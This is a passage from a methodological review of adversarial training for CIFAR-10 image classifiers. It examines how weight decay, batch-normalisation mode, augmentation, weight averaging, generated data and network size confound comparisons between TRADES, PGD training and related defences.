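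Suppose a paper runs TRADES with a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and PGD training with 5 × 10⁻⁴. TRADES then appears to lose by 1.25 points, because its true advantage of 2.22 is smaller than the 3.47 points that PGD training gained from the higher weight decay. If a second paper swaps the values, TRADES appears to win by 5.11 points. Both papers would describe their result as a comparison of TRADES with PGD training, but their estimates would differ by more than six points.

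In slides for a conference talk, Pang and colleagues use this to explain why papers disagreed about whether TRADES or PGD training is better. Zhang and colleagues used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for both methods and found TRADES ahead. Rice and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴ for TRADES and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for PGD training, and found PGD training ahead. Gowal and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴ for both and again found TRADES ahead. Pang and colleagues conclude that none of the three groups was wrong. Their explanation fits well. Based on the table, PGD training should lead by 1.25 points with the weight decays that Rice and colleagues used, and it led by 1.8 points at their best checkpoints.

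The scores in the table appear to come from single runs, so chance affects them. Repeated runs of similar networks had standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.24 points. If each score has a standard deviation of about 0.2, the difference between two scores has one of about 0.3, and the interaction, which combines four scores, has one of about 0.4. The TRADES lead is much larger than this variation, but an interaction of −0.58 could be chance. On WRN-34-20 the TRADES lead shrank from 2.15 to 0.96, an interaction of −1.19, which makes a real effect more likely. The lead may shrink because TRADES already supplies some of the regularisation that weight decay would otherwise provide.

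The size of the weight-decay effect also varies between methods. For FastAT and FreeAT, two forms of adversarial training that need less compute, the same increase in weight decay gained only 1.07 and 1.42 points. Experimenters therefore can't correct a published comparison by subtracting a standard amount for weight decay, and have to retrain the weaker arm instead.

### What remains of the early-stopping claim

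Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the gains of newer methods. To test this, Gowal and colleagues used the same network (WRN-28-10), weight decay (5 × 10⁻⁴) and stopping rule, based on held-out images, for every method. They also tried training at radii slightly larger than the 8/255 used in the final test.

| Method and training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
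|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| PGD training, 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% |
| TRADES, 8.8/255 | 82.93% | 52.80% |
| MART, 8/255 | 80.51% | 51.93% |

At the standard radius, TRADES and MART each scored about 1.1 points higher than the early-stopped baseline, well beyond that baseline's standard deviation of 0.23. The strong form of the claim, that early-stopped PGD training is as robust as the best newer methods, is therefore wrong for TRADES, as Gowal and colleagues say directly.

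The weaker form is well supported, since the original nine-point TRADES lead shrinks to one or two points when stopping and weight decay match. Even with this smaller lead, TRADES had about two points less clean accuracy in both teams' experiments. MART had over four points less.

PGD training can make a similar trade. Raising its training radius to 9.6/255 increased robust accuracy by 1.01 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.25 points, which almost closed the gap to TRADES. This suggests that much of the TRADES advantage comes from a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. But TRADES also gained from a larger radius, and it was still 0.99 points ahead when each method used its best radius. That advantage is less certain than the one at the standard radius, because it is the difference between the highest of three test scores for each method. With 500,000 extra unlabelled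 images, larger radii helped PGD training and hurt TRADES, and the gap between their best scores fell to 0.68 points.

### Why robust accuracy is more sensitive than clean accuracy

A clean image counts as correct if it lies on the right side of the decision boundary, however close it is. It counts as robust only if the boundary is also more than 8/255 away in every direction the attacker can use. If a higher weight decay moves the nearest boundary from 7/255 to 9/255 away, the clean prediction stays the same but the image becomes robust. Small changes in distance across many images can change robust accuracy by several points without affecting clean accuracy.

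Pang and colleagues support this explanation with plots of the decision boundary around test images, which show wider margins at a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ than at the lower values. The plots cover a few images and two directions for each, so they illustrate the explanation but do not measure how far the boundary moved on average. Robust overfitting could also help explain the result, since it starts sooner at low weight decay and does not reduce clean accuracy.

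Robust accuracy is more sensitive than clean accuracy to weight decay across the values that papers normally use, but not in general. In the experiment by Gowal and colleagues, robust accuracy varied by 1.46 points between weight decays of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻³, while clean accuracy varied by only 0.31. Removing weight decay altogether lowered clean accuracy by 6.16 points and robust accuracy by 5.06. Raising it to 5 × 10⁻³ also lowered clean accuracy more than robust accuracy.

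Research on ordinary training gives conflicting evidence about the mechanism. Some networks become more robust long after they have fitted their training data. This delayed robustness tends to accompany a fall in local complexity, which is roughly the number of linear pieces that a ReLU network has near the data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) found that, in a small network trained on part of MNIST, this fall came earlier with higher weight decay. But *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) cites work by Humayun and colleagues in which weight decay delayed a related change in local complexity, and for that reason sets weight decay to zero in most of its experiments. It also measures robustness at a radius of 0.0025, or about 0.6/255. We can infer little from either result about adversarial training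 at 8/255. The wider-margin explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far.

### Batch-normalisation mode

Most CIFAR-10 networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network on a steady scale. For each channel, the layer subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. In train mode, it computes both from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the others in the batch. It also updates running averages of these statistics. In eval mode, it uses the stored averages, so the finished network can classify a single image predictably.

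Ordinary training uses train mode, and testing uses eval mode. Adversarial training also runs the network on images while PGD builds the perturbation, and it isn't obvious which mode to use for this step. Rice and colleagues used train mode, and Zhang and colleagues used eval mode.

If the network is in train mode during the attack, each of the ten PGD steps updates the batch-normalisation running averages, and the weight update adds an eleventh update. Ten of every eleven updates therefore come from unfinished adversarial images, although the network uses those averages at test time. If the network is switched to eval mode for the attack, only the finished images update the averages, and the attack targets the network in the mode a real attacker would face.

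Pang and colleagues compared train and eval mode on six architectures. Eval mode raised clean accuracy on all six, by 0.89 to 1.91 percentage points, and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction. Failing to match the mode is therefore unlikely to create a false gain in robustness, but it can easily make a defence seem to reduce clean accuracy less than it does. The original TRADES code used eval mode, so a comparison with a train-mode PGD baseline would understate how much clean accuracy TRADES loses.

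### Batch size and optimiser

A larger batch means fewer weight updates per epoch. Many researchers compensate with the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. On WRN-34-10, going from 128 to 512 images per batch without scaling the learning rate cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%. With scaling, accuracy was 55.49%.

Some of that loss may be a weight-decay effect. At each SGD update, weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate times the weight-decay coefficient. At the same learning rate, a batch size of 512 gives a quarter as many updates per epoch as a batch size of 128, so the total shrinkage per epoch matches that of a weight decay of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ at a batch size of 128. Interpolating between the scores for 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ predicts 50.1%, and the measured score was 50.17%. For a batch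 size of 256, the same calculation predicts 52.8%, and the measured score was 52.90%. The match could be a coincidence, since fewer updates also leave the network less time to learn. Still, two arms with the same weight-decay coefficient can have very different amounts of regularisation if their batch sizes or learning rates differ.

Replacing SGD with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, lowered AutoAttack accuracy on WRN-34-10 from 52.19% to 46.52%. AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, scored 45.79%. But Pang and colleagues report only one initial learning rate for these two optimisers, 0.0001, a thousand times lower than for SGD. If the AdamW run kept the default weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the decay would have shrunk the weights by only about 0.2% over the whole run, which is almost the same as using no weight decay. The experiment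 therefore doesn't show that AdamW is worse when properly tuned.

### Label smoothing and other small effects

Label smoothing failed as a replacement for adversarial training, but it may still help when the two are combined. Pang and colleagues found gains of up to 0.8 points under AutoAttack, while Gowal and colleagues found no clear pattern. The two teams also disagree about other small changes to training.

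| Change to PGD training | Effect on WRN-34-10 (Pang and colleagues) | Effect on WRN-28-10 (Gowal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | +0.55 | −0.54 |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | +0.51 | −0.19 |
| Batch size of 512, higher learning rate | −1.11 (ten-step PGD) | +0.88 |

Three of the four effects have opposite signs in the two columns. The higher learning rates in the bottom row also differ, because the teams scaled from different starting points. The effects are small, close to the variation between repeated runs, so neither column is a reliable guide to what a new experiment will find. It is safest to use the same value in every arm.

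Because smoothing can make cross-entropy attacks unreliable, Pang and colleagues also attacked ResNet-18 networks using two losses, with 1,000 PGD steps and ten restarts. At a smoothing strength of 0.2, accuracy rose by 0.61 points under cross-entropy and by 0.35 under a loss based on the logit gap, so the gain was probably real. At 0.4, accuracy rose by 0.65 points under cross-entropy but fell by 0.11 under the logit-gap loss, so testing with cross-entropy PGD alone would have suggested a benefit that did not appear under the other attack.

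The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, matters more in small networks. Under TRADES, softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, gained 1.39 points on ResNet-18 in train mode but only 0.08 on WRN-34-10 in eval mode. Some other activations needed a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁵ because the usual 5 × 10⁻⁴ made them much worse. Giving every arm the same weight decay would be unfair to those activations.

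The attack used during training has a larger effect. Gowal and colleagues found that PGD training with four steps gave 47.91% robust accuracy, compared with 50.80% for ten steps and 51.31% for sixteen. Pang and colleagues tested a method that stops the PGD steps early for some training images. On WRN-34-10, it raised clean accuracy by at least two points. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.11 points under ten-step PGD, but by 2.00 to 2.75 points under AutoAttack.

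### Recent benchmarks and newer networks

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) is the most thorough recent attempt to match settings. It covers fast adversarial training, which uses one or a few attack steps to save computation. The study reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each three times. On CIFAR-10, every method used a ResNet-18, SGD with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a batch size of 128, 100 epochs, label smoothing of 0.4 and the same 1,000 held-out images for choosing the checkpoint.

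Pan and Yao's finding that fast methods can surpass PGD training on CIFAR-10 holds only against the PGD baseline without weight averaging. Their benchmark lists PGD training at 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack without averaging and 50.49% with it. Fifteen of the nineteen fast methods score above 44.33%, one of them by only 0.01 points, and none scores above 50.49%. Pan and Yao state that they applied weight averaging to every method, so the fast methods should be compared with the 50.49% baseline.

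Pan and Yao also argue that label smoothing and weight averaging give no method an advantage because every method gets them. That would be true if every method benefited equally, but the TRADES example shows that a shared setting can help one method more than another. Using identical settings removes one source of unfairness, but the comparison may still favour some methods.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) instead tuned each arm separately. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small image datasets, using both PGD-style training and TRADES at 4/255. The networks included newer convolutional designs such as ConvNeXt, attention-based vision transformers such as ViT and Swin, and hybrids of the two. All used AdamW. An automatic search chose the learning rates, the weight decays and whether to use a cosine schedule, with 140 minutes of computing time for each configuration. TRADES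 did better overall, especially on large networks, but the two methods tied on attention-based networks. The ranking combined clean accuracy with performance under three types of adversarial attack and common image corruptions, so it covers more than robust accuracy at one radius.

The study fixed β, which sets the strength of the TRADES penalty, at 1. The stated reason was that standard adversarial training with PGD has no equivalent setting, so tuning β would give TRADES an unfair advantage. This is a sensible precaution, but PGD training does have a comparable setting, its training radius. Tuning β and the radius with the same number of trials would be fairer than tuning neither, because 1 may be a poor value of β for TRADES.

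Neither study reports how robust accuracy changes with weight decay, so the size of the effect in newer networks remains uncertain. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), another recent study, left basic settings unmatched. It adversarially trained convolutional networks with an exponential learning-rate schedule and stopped training according to the loss on clean validation images, while its vision transformers had a cosine schedule and a fixed 300 epochs. Any difference in robustness between the two families could come from the schedule or the stopping rule.

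### Which settings to match first

For a new defence, it's worth reporting results both with identical settings in every arm, to show what the new loss does under one recipe, and with each arm tuned with equal effort, to show which method is better at its best. A recipe that suits the baseline is a good starting point. Pang and colleagues recommend SGD with momentum, a batch size of 128, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and eval mode while PGD builds the perturbations. The list below is ordered roughly from the largest measured effect on robust accuracy to the smallest.

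1. Match the stopping rule, number of epochs and learning-rate schedule. Replacing a stepped schedule with a cosine one cost Gowal and colleagues 3.31 points.
2. Match weight decay, and check that the code defines it in the same way for every arm. When tuning it, try at least 1 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, and let the schedule vary too.
3. Use the same optimiser. If a method needs a different one, tune the learning rate and weight decay again for that optimiser.
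4. Match the batch size and learning rate together, including the number of images per processor if the hardware differs.
5. Match the training attack's radius, number of steps, step size and starting point. Even 0.031 and 8/255 are not interchangeable: TRADES averaged 54.28% at the first and 53.94% at the second.
6. Match the activation function, especially in small networks.
7. Match label smoothing, and test smoothed networks with a logit-gap loss as well as cross-entropy.
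8. Match the batch-normalisation mode, mainly to keep the clean-accuracy comparison fair.
9. Match any warm-up, in which the learning rate or attack radius starts near zero and rises over the first epochs. It changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most half a point in the tests by Pang and colleagues.

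## Matching data augmentation, weight averaging and extra training data

Two arms with identical optimiser settings can still differ in their training images, or in whether the experimenter tests averaged weights. On CIFAR-10, these choices have raised robust accuracy by more than any change of loss has in the matched comparisons so far. The best robust accuracy for a WRN-70-16 trained only on CIFAR-10 or on images generated from it rose from 57.14% in 2020 to 70.69% in 2023. Both networks were trained with TRADES, and nearly all of the rise came from generated images and the longer training they made worthwhile.

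### Cutout, CutMix, mixup and averaged weights

Cutout blanks out a square patch of a training image. CutMix fills the patch with part of another training image and splits the label by area, so a cat image with a dog patch over 30% of it is labelled 70% cat and 30% dog. Mixup blends two whole images, and a small value of its parameter α keeps most blends close to one of the two originals.

The order of augmentation and attack also matters in adversarial training. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports significantly better results when images are augmented before they are attacked. A patch pasted in after the attack covers part of the perturbation, which weakens the training attack.

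Weight averaging leaves the training itself unchanged. Alongside the current weights θ, the program keeps a second set θ′ and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

The experimenter then tests θ′ instead of θ. The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − τ) updates, where τ is the decay rate. With τ = 0.999, that is about 1,000 updates, or ten epochs at a batch size of 512 and two and a half at 128. Two arms with the same τ and different batch sizes therefore average over different numbers of epochs. In their 2020 experiments, Gowal and colleagues allowed for this by using a τ of 0.995 at a batch size of 1,024 and its square root, about 0.9975, at 512.

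In the same experiments, without extra data, weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by 1.41 points, while switching from PGD training to TRADES raised it by 1.11. The averaging figure appears to be the best of several decay rates, so the two gains are about equal. If a new loss is tested with averaged weights against a baseline without them, it could therefore appear to help as much as TRADES even if the loss itself has no effect. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, the advantage from averaging was six points.

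Weight averaging also makes results less sensitive to the choice of checkpoint. Gowal and colleagues found that the averaged weights stayed near their peak performance for about 25 epochs, whereas the unaveraged weights peaked only briefly after a drop in the learning rate.

### Why CutMix failed and then worked

Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmentation beyond crops and flips helps adversarial training when combined with weight averaging. The evidence available by 2020 had suggested that such augmentation didn't help. Rice and colleagues had found that cutout and mixup gave no improvement over early stopping alone, and Gowal and colleagues had reached the same conclusion. Rebuffi and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks with TRADES for 400 epochs, chose checkpoints on held-out images and tested with AutoAttack and one other attack.

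| | Current weights | Averaged weights | Effect of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard crops | 53.66% | 54.44% | +0.78 |
| CutMix | 52.53% | 57.50% | +4.97 |
| Effect of CutMix | −1.13 | +3.06 | +4.19 (interaction) |

CutMix lowered robust accuracy by about one percentage point without weight averaging and raised it by three points with weight averaging. The earlier negative results were probably correct for the networks they came from, which were trained without weight averaging.

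Compared with the top-left cell, averaging alone raises the score by 0.78 percentage points and CutMix alone lowers it by 1.13. A sensible researcher who tested each component separately would drop CutMix and never try the pair. Adding the two effects predicts 53.31% for the combination, but it scored 57.50%.

Ablations often start instead from the full method and remove one component at a time. Removing averaging loses 4.97 points here and removing CutMix loses 3.06, which add up to 8.03, but the full method is only 3.84 points better than the starting recipe. The difference of 4.19 points is the interaction between the two components, which this kind of ablation counts twice. The fourth cell, with neither component, is also needed to see that CutMix, which looks valuable in this ablation, is useless without averaging.

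Chance can't explain an interaction this large. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), a longer first version of the work, reports that ten runs with averaged weights had a standard deviation of 0.39 points for standard crops and 0.24 for CutMix. The 1.13-point loss from CutMix without averaging is less certain, since it is only about twice the chance variation between two such runs.

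Another reason the table probably overstates the interaction a little is that both averaged arms used τ = 0.999. That was the best value tested for CutMix, but standard crops did best at 0.9925, which averages over only about 130 updates. The baseline would have gained more from averaging with τ = 0.9925. An experimenter should tune τ separately for each arm on held-out images, choosing from the same list of values.

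The best network in the study, a WRN-70-16 with CutMix and weight averaging, reached 60.07% robust accuracy. The same network with weight averaging and standard crops reached 57.17%, so CutMix added 2.90 points. CutMix also raised clean accuracy from 86.02% to 87.25%. On a ResNet-18, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 1.76 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.55 points.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain the interaction by comparing weight averaging to an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. An ensemble helps most when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. With standard crops, robust overfitting set in after the learning rate dropped, so the later weights in the average were worse. With CutMix, accuracy stayed level while individual predictions kept changing. On the 10,000 test images, each of three snapshots from one CutMix run made about 888 errors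 that neither of the other two made.

To test the idea, they averaged the predictions of two separately trained networks. With CutMix, the pair scored 56.35%, which was 3.82 points above a single network and gives the 52.53% in the table. With standard crops, the pair scored 55.69%, which they compared with 54.44% for a single network with averaged weights, a gain of 1.25 points. If the pair used unaveraged weights, as the CutMix pair must have, the fair comparison is with 53.66%, and the gain is 2.03 points. CutMix still benefits more, but by less than the published figures suggest.

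The largest gain from averaging doesn't fit the explanation well. It came with no augmentation at all, not even crops, where averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%. Overfitting should be worst in that arm, so averaging should have helped it least. The interaction between CutMix and averaging is well established, but the reason for it is less certain.

It may also apply only to the usual kind of classifier. In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) trained a separate network to recognise each class and found that AutoAugment improved robustness without weight averaging. This evidence is weak because Yin tested augmentation on only one class's network and chose checkpoints using the test set.

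Details of an augmentation can matter as much as the choice to use one. In the first version of the Rebuffi study, AutoAugment and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions, lowered robust accuracy. In the final version they reached robust accuracy of 55.68% and 55.46%, about a point above standard crops. Removing three of RandAugment's distortions, including colour inversion, added another 1.05 points. Two arms that use RandAugment therefore need the same list of distortions at the same strengths.

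### Extra photographs with guessed labels

Extra training images have a larger effect than any augmentation. Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. The images had no CIFAR-10 labels, so the team used an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to label them, a method called pseudo-labelling. The extra images raised the robust accuracy of PGD training on a WRN-28-10 from 50.80% to 58.41%. The standard deviation was about a quarter of a percentage point over ten runs each with and without the extra images.

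The arms also differed in their training schedule. The baseline used batches of 128 for 78,000 updates, and the arm with extra data used batches of 1,024, half of them CIFAR-10 images, for 19,500 updates. Both processed about ten million CIFAR-10 images, counting repeats, but the second arm also processed about ten million extra images and made a quarter as many updates.

The schedule is unlikely to explain much of the 7.61-point gain, because robust accuracy changed by less than a point when the same team changed the batch size and learning rate without adding data. Isolating the effect of the extra data still requires a baseline trained only on CIFAR-10 images, with batches of 1,024 and 19,500 updates.

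Two arms that each use 500,000 extra images can also differ in how those images were selected and what share of each batch they make up, and both affect the result. Gowal and colleagues gained 0.71 points by using a different classifier to select a new set of the same size from the same collection. Raising the share of extra images in each batch from 50% to 70% gained 0.95 points. A set of a million images did slightly worse than the new set of 500,000, probably because the additional images were less like CIFAR-10. With the original set, TRADES led PGD training by 1.04 points, so a mismatch in selection or batch share could hide most of that lead or nearly double it.

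Extra data can change the ranking of methods as well as their scores. MART's lead over PGD training disappeared with the extra images, and the benefit of weight averaging fell from 1.41 points to 0.73. A defence that helps a network trained on 50,000 images may not help one trained on ten times as many, so it's worth testing in both settings.

### Generated images

The Tiny Images collection was later withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced it with images from a generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Their best generator, a diffusion model called DDPM, turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. They drew a million images from it, labelled them with an ordinary classifier and mixed them with the originals during adversarial training.

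Adding one million generated images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 from 57.14% to 63.58%. With 100 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, it reached 66.10%. The total gain was 8.96 points, without a new loss: 6.44 came from the first million images and 2.52 from the hundredfold increase in images together with much longer training.

The kind of image matters even when the number is fixed. With a million generated images, WRN-28-10 networks scored between 55.51% and 60.73%, depending on which of four generators supplied the images. The baseline without generated images scored 54.44%. Even blurry random images, drawn from a simple statistical fit to the pixels of each class, raised the score by up to 0.93 points, almost as much as TRADES adds to PGD training.

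*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model, EDM, and reached 70.69% on the same architecture. Its tables include two comparisons with earlier DDPM results at the same batch size and number of epochs.

| WRN-70-16 with TRADES-style training | DDPM images | EDM images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 epochs, batch size 512 | 63.74% (1 million) | 65.54% (1 million) | +1.80 |
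| 2,000 epochs, batch size 1,024 | 66.11% (100 million) | 70.69% (50 million) | +4.58 |

With equal data, 1.80 points of the published 4.58-point gain remain. But having more images can't explain the 4.58-point gain, because Wang and colleagues used half as many. Better images may help more when training runs longer.

In the first row, labelling and image selection differed as well as the generator. EDM produced images for a requested class, so no classifier had to guess their labels, and Wang and colleagues kept only the 20% of images that a classifier scored highest. In their test on WRN-28-10, requesting a class instead of labelling the images afterwards added 0.90 points.

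Their most useful experiment for designing a baseline varied only the number of generated images. Every WRN-28-10 network trained for 400 epochs with batches of 512, and each epoch contained 50,000 images regardless of the size of the generated set, so all the networks received the same number of updates.

| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
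| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first million generated images added 8.98 points at the best checkpoint, and the next 49 million added 1.18. But training ran for 400 epochs of 50,000 images, or 20 million in total, of which at most 16 million were generated. The network in the bottom row therefore can't have trained on most of its 50 million generated images, so the table gives little evidence of how much the full set could add in a longer run.

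Robust overfitting also disappeared at around 500,000 generated images, so the stopping rule matters far more for an arm trained without them. The apparent benefit of generated data between the top and bottom rows is 10.16 points at the best checkpoints and 19.22 at the end of training.

Training length raises a similar problem. In a separate experiment with batches of 2,048, doubling the run from 400 to 800 epochs raised robust accuracy by 1.97 points with 20 million generated images and lowered it by 1.44 points without them, even though both arms used early stopping. Both arms need the same number of updates, but a single training length can favour one of them. Training both arms at the same two or three lengths would show whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

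### CutMix again, with more data

The three-point gain from CutMix mostly disappeared when extra images were available. All the networks below used averaged weights. The EDM row comes from Wang and colleagues, and the other rows from the two versions of the Rebuffi study.

| Network | Extra images | Standard crops | CutMix | Effect of CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | None | 54.44% | 57.50% | +3.06 |
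| WRN-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | 63.05% | 62.06% | −0.99 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million from DDPM | 60.73% | 60.73% | 0.00 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million from EDM | 63.35% | 62.81% | −0.54 |
| WRN-70-16 | None | 57.17% | 60.07% | +2.90 |
| WRN-70-16 | 500,000 photographs | 65.88% | 66.56% | +0.68 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million from DDPM | 63.58% | 64.20% | +0.62 |

CutMix therefore clearly helps only with weight averaging and limited data, at least on the smaller network. Wang and colleagues tried four other augmentations with their EDM images, and none beat standard crops on robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the smaller network lacks the capacity to use both extra images and augmentation. The positive effects on the WRN-70-16 are consistent with that explanation, but they are small and appear to come from single comparisons.

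A baseline recipe tuned without extra data may therefore be wrong when extra data is added. If someone testing a new defence added a million EDM images to both arms and kept CutMix in both, the comparison would be matched, but the baseline would be slightly weakened.

### Do synthetic images reveal the test set?

Pan and Yao banned synthetic data from their benchmark. They argue that hundreds of millions of generated images blur the boundary between the training and test distributions, so robustness estimates may be too high. They cite an earlier paper for this claim, and their benchmark can't test it because it excludes such data.

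Test images could leak directly into the generated data only if the generator had trained on them. The generators behind the best-known results apparently had not. Rebuffi and colleagues confirmed with the makers of the DDPM model that it had used only the training set. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which reused images from Wang and colleagues' generator, reports that this generator also used only the training set. Such a generator can reproduce a test image only by coincidence, or if the training set already contains a near-copy.

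Gowal and colleagues (2021) provide some indirect evidence on whether a generator copies training or test images. For each of 10,000 DDPM images, they found the most similar image among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. The closest match was a training image in 29.29% of cases and a test image in 29.17%. For images made with mixup, the figures were 90.34% and 3.91%. A generator that had memorised its training images would also match them far more often than test images, while one that had copied test images would match those more often.

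The near-equal split is also consistent with Pan and Yao's description, since the generated images are as close to the test images as to the training images. The disagreement is about whether that is a fault. If the generator has learned from the training images what CIFAR-10 pictures look like in general, higher test accuracy is ordinary generalisation, not bias. That accuracy may still overstate how robust the network would be on photographs from other sources.

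The similarity check has limits. Gowal and colleagues warn that their distance measure is inaccurate, and a sample of 10,000 could easily miss a few thousand near-copies among 100 million images. A better test would be to delete every generated image that closely resembles a test image, retrain the model and see whether its score falls. The 2020 study took a similar step when it removed copies of CIFAR-10 test images from Tiny Images before selecting its extra data. Testing on newly collected photographs would also help. Until someone reports such tests with the largest amounts of generated data, a small bias remains possible, but the evidence for a serious one is weak.

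A more practical danger is a generator that brings in outside data. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, Wang and colleagues first trained the generator, EDM, on that dataset alone. Adding a million generated images raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. When the generator was trained on the much larger ImageNet instead, robust accuracy reached 31.30%. The second run also used a larger share of generated images in each batch, but most of the difference probably comes from the ImageNet photographs used to train the generator. Wang and colleagues disclose this clearly, but readers of a less careful paper could miss it if the results were labelled only "generated data".

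Any bias matters less in a comparison between defences if both use the same synthetic images, because it would tend to raise both scores and largely cancel in the difference. It wouldn't cancel completely if one defence could make better use of the images.

### Giving both arms the same images

| Possible confound | What to keep the same in both arms | A further comparison worth running |
|---|---|---|
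| Augmentation | Distortions, their strengths, and their order relative to the attack | Standard crops in both arms |
| Weight averaging | Use of averaged or current weights, and the values of τ tried | Current weights in both arms |
| Extra photographs | The image files, their labels and their share of each batch | No extra images in either arm |
| Generated images | The generator and its training data, the selection rule, the image files, their labels and their share of each batch | One million images in both arms |
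| Training length | Batch size, number of updates and stopping rule | A longer run for both arms |

The most reliable way to match extra images is to use the same published files, because two papers that use the same generator can still select images differently. Wang and colleagues kept the million images that were easiest for a classifier to recognise, while *Raising the Bar* picked a million at random to avoid any bias from the classifier.

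*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) compares PGD training and TRADES, both using 20 million EDM images on a WRN-28-10, with the same batch size and 400 epochs. Under AutoAttack, TRADES scored 63.03% (standard deviation 0.13) and PGD training 62.42% (0.11), a difference of 0.61 points. Under 100-step PGD, PGD training scored higher, with 66.23% against 65.74% for TRADES.

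Wang and colleagues reported 64.27% for TRADES with the same network, number of generated images, batch size and training length. That is 1.24 points above the TRADES score in the matched comparison, and the gap is twice TRADES's lead over PGD there. Combining their TRADES score with the PGD score from the matched comparison would raise that lead to 1.85 points, so copying a baseline from another lab isn't safe even when the data match.

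Recent work uses diffusion models for more than generating training images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, add a term to the TRADES loss that pulls the classifier's internal representation of an attacked image towards the diffusion model's representation of the same image. They use the sets of 1, 20 and 50 million images that Wang and colleagues released, and the EDM model that generated them. They report gains in both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

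Reusing the generator is a good design choice, because a newer diffusion model would have added a second difference between the arms, and any gain could have come from its being a more accurate model of the images. A third arm that aligns the classifier with an ordinary network trained on the same data could test whether the gain depends on using a diffusion model. If that arm improved just as much, the gain would come from having a second network to align with.

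## Matching model size and computing cost

Two arms with the same training settings and images can still differ in network size. A larger network can fit more complicated decision boundaries and takes more computation to train and run. Mądry and colleagues varied size and defence together in their original PGD experiments on CIFAR-10. They used a narrow residual network and one with layers ten times as wide, and attacked both with PGD at 8/255.

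| | Narrow | Wide | Effect of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.8% | 3.5% | +2.7 |
| PGD training | 43.7% | 45.8% | +2.1 |
| Effect of PGD training | +42.9 | +42.3 | −0.6 (interaction) |

Comparing the narrow undefended network with the wide defended one would show a gain of 45.0 points, only two or three of which come from width. Size is therefore a minor confound when testing whether adversarial training beats ordinary training. It matters much more when testing whether a new method beats PGD training, because the 2.1 points gained from width are about twice the TRADES lead in most of the matched comparisons.

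Width had a larger influence on clean accuracy. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points on the narrow network (from 92.7% to 79.4%) and by 7.9 points on the wide one (from 95.2% to 87.3%), so the drop from the same defence was 5.4 points smaller on the wide network.

The 2.1-point effect of width under PGD training may be an underestimate. At the end of training, the wide network's loss on attacked training images was 0.0218, compared with 1.11 for the narrow one. The wide network had almost memorised its attacked images, so it had probably lost some robust test accuracy to overfitting. Early stopping might have shown a larger effect.

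Mądry and colleagues also concluded that capacity alone helps, because widening the undefended network raised its accuracy under single-step FGSM from 27.5% to 32.7%. This is weak evidence of robustness at 8/255. The undefended network on RobustBench scores 0.00% under AutoAttack, so the 3.5% in the table may only be images on which PGD failed. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) similarly reports that widening a seven-layer network made it more resistant to simple gradient attacks, but not to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises the perturbation more thoroughly.

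Capacity can also determine whether a defence works at all. On MNIST, the smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training worked on the same networks. Someone who tested only at that size would have concluded that adversarial training is useless. Extra width did not fix a weak defence, since CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM examples had 0.0% accuracy under PGD at both widths.

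### What a larger network adds to PGD training

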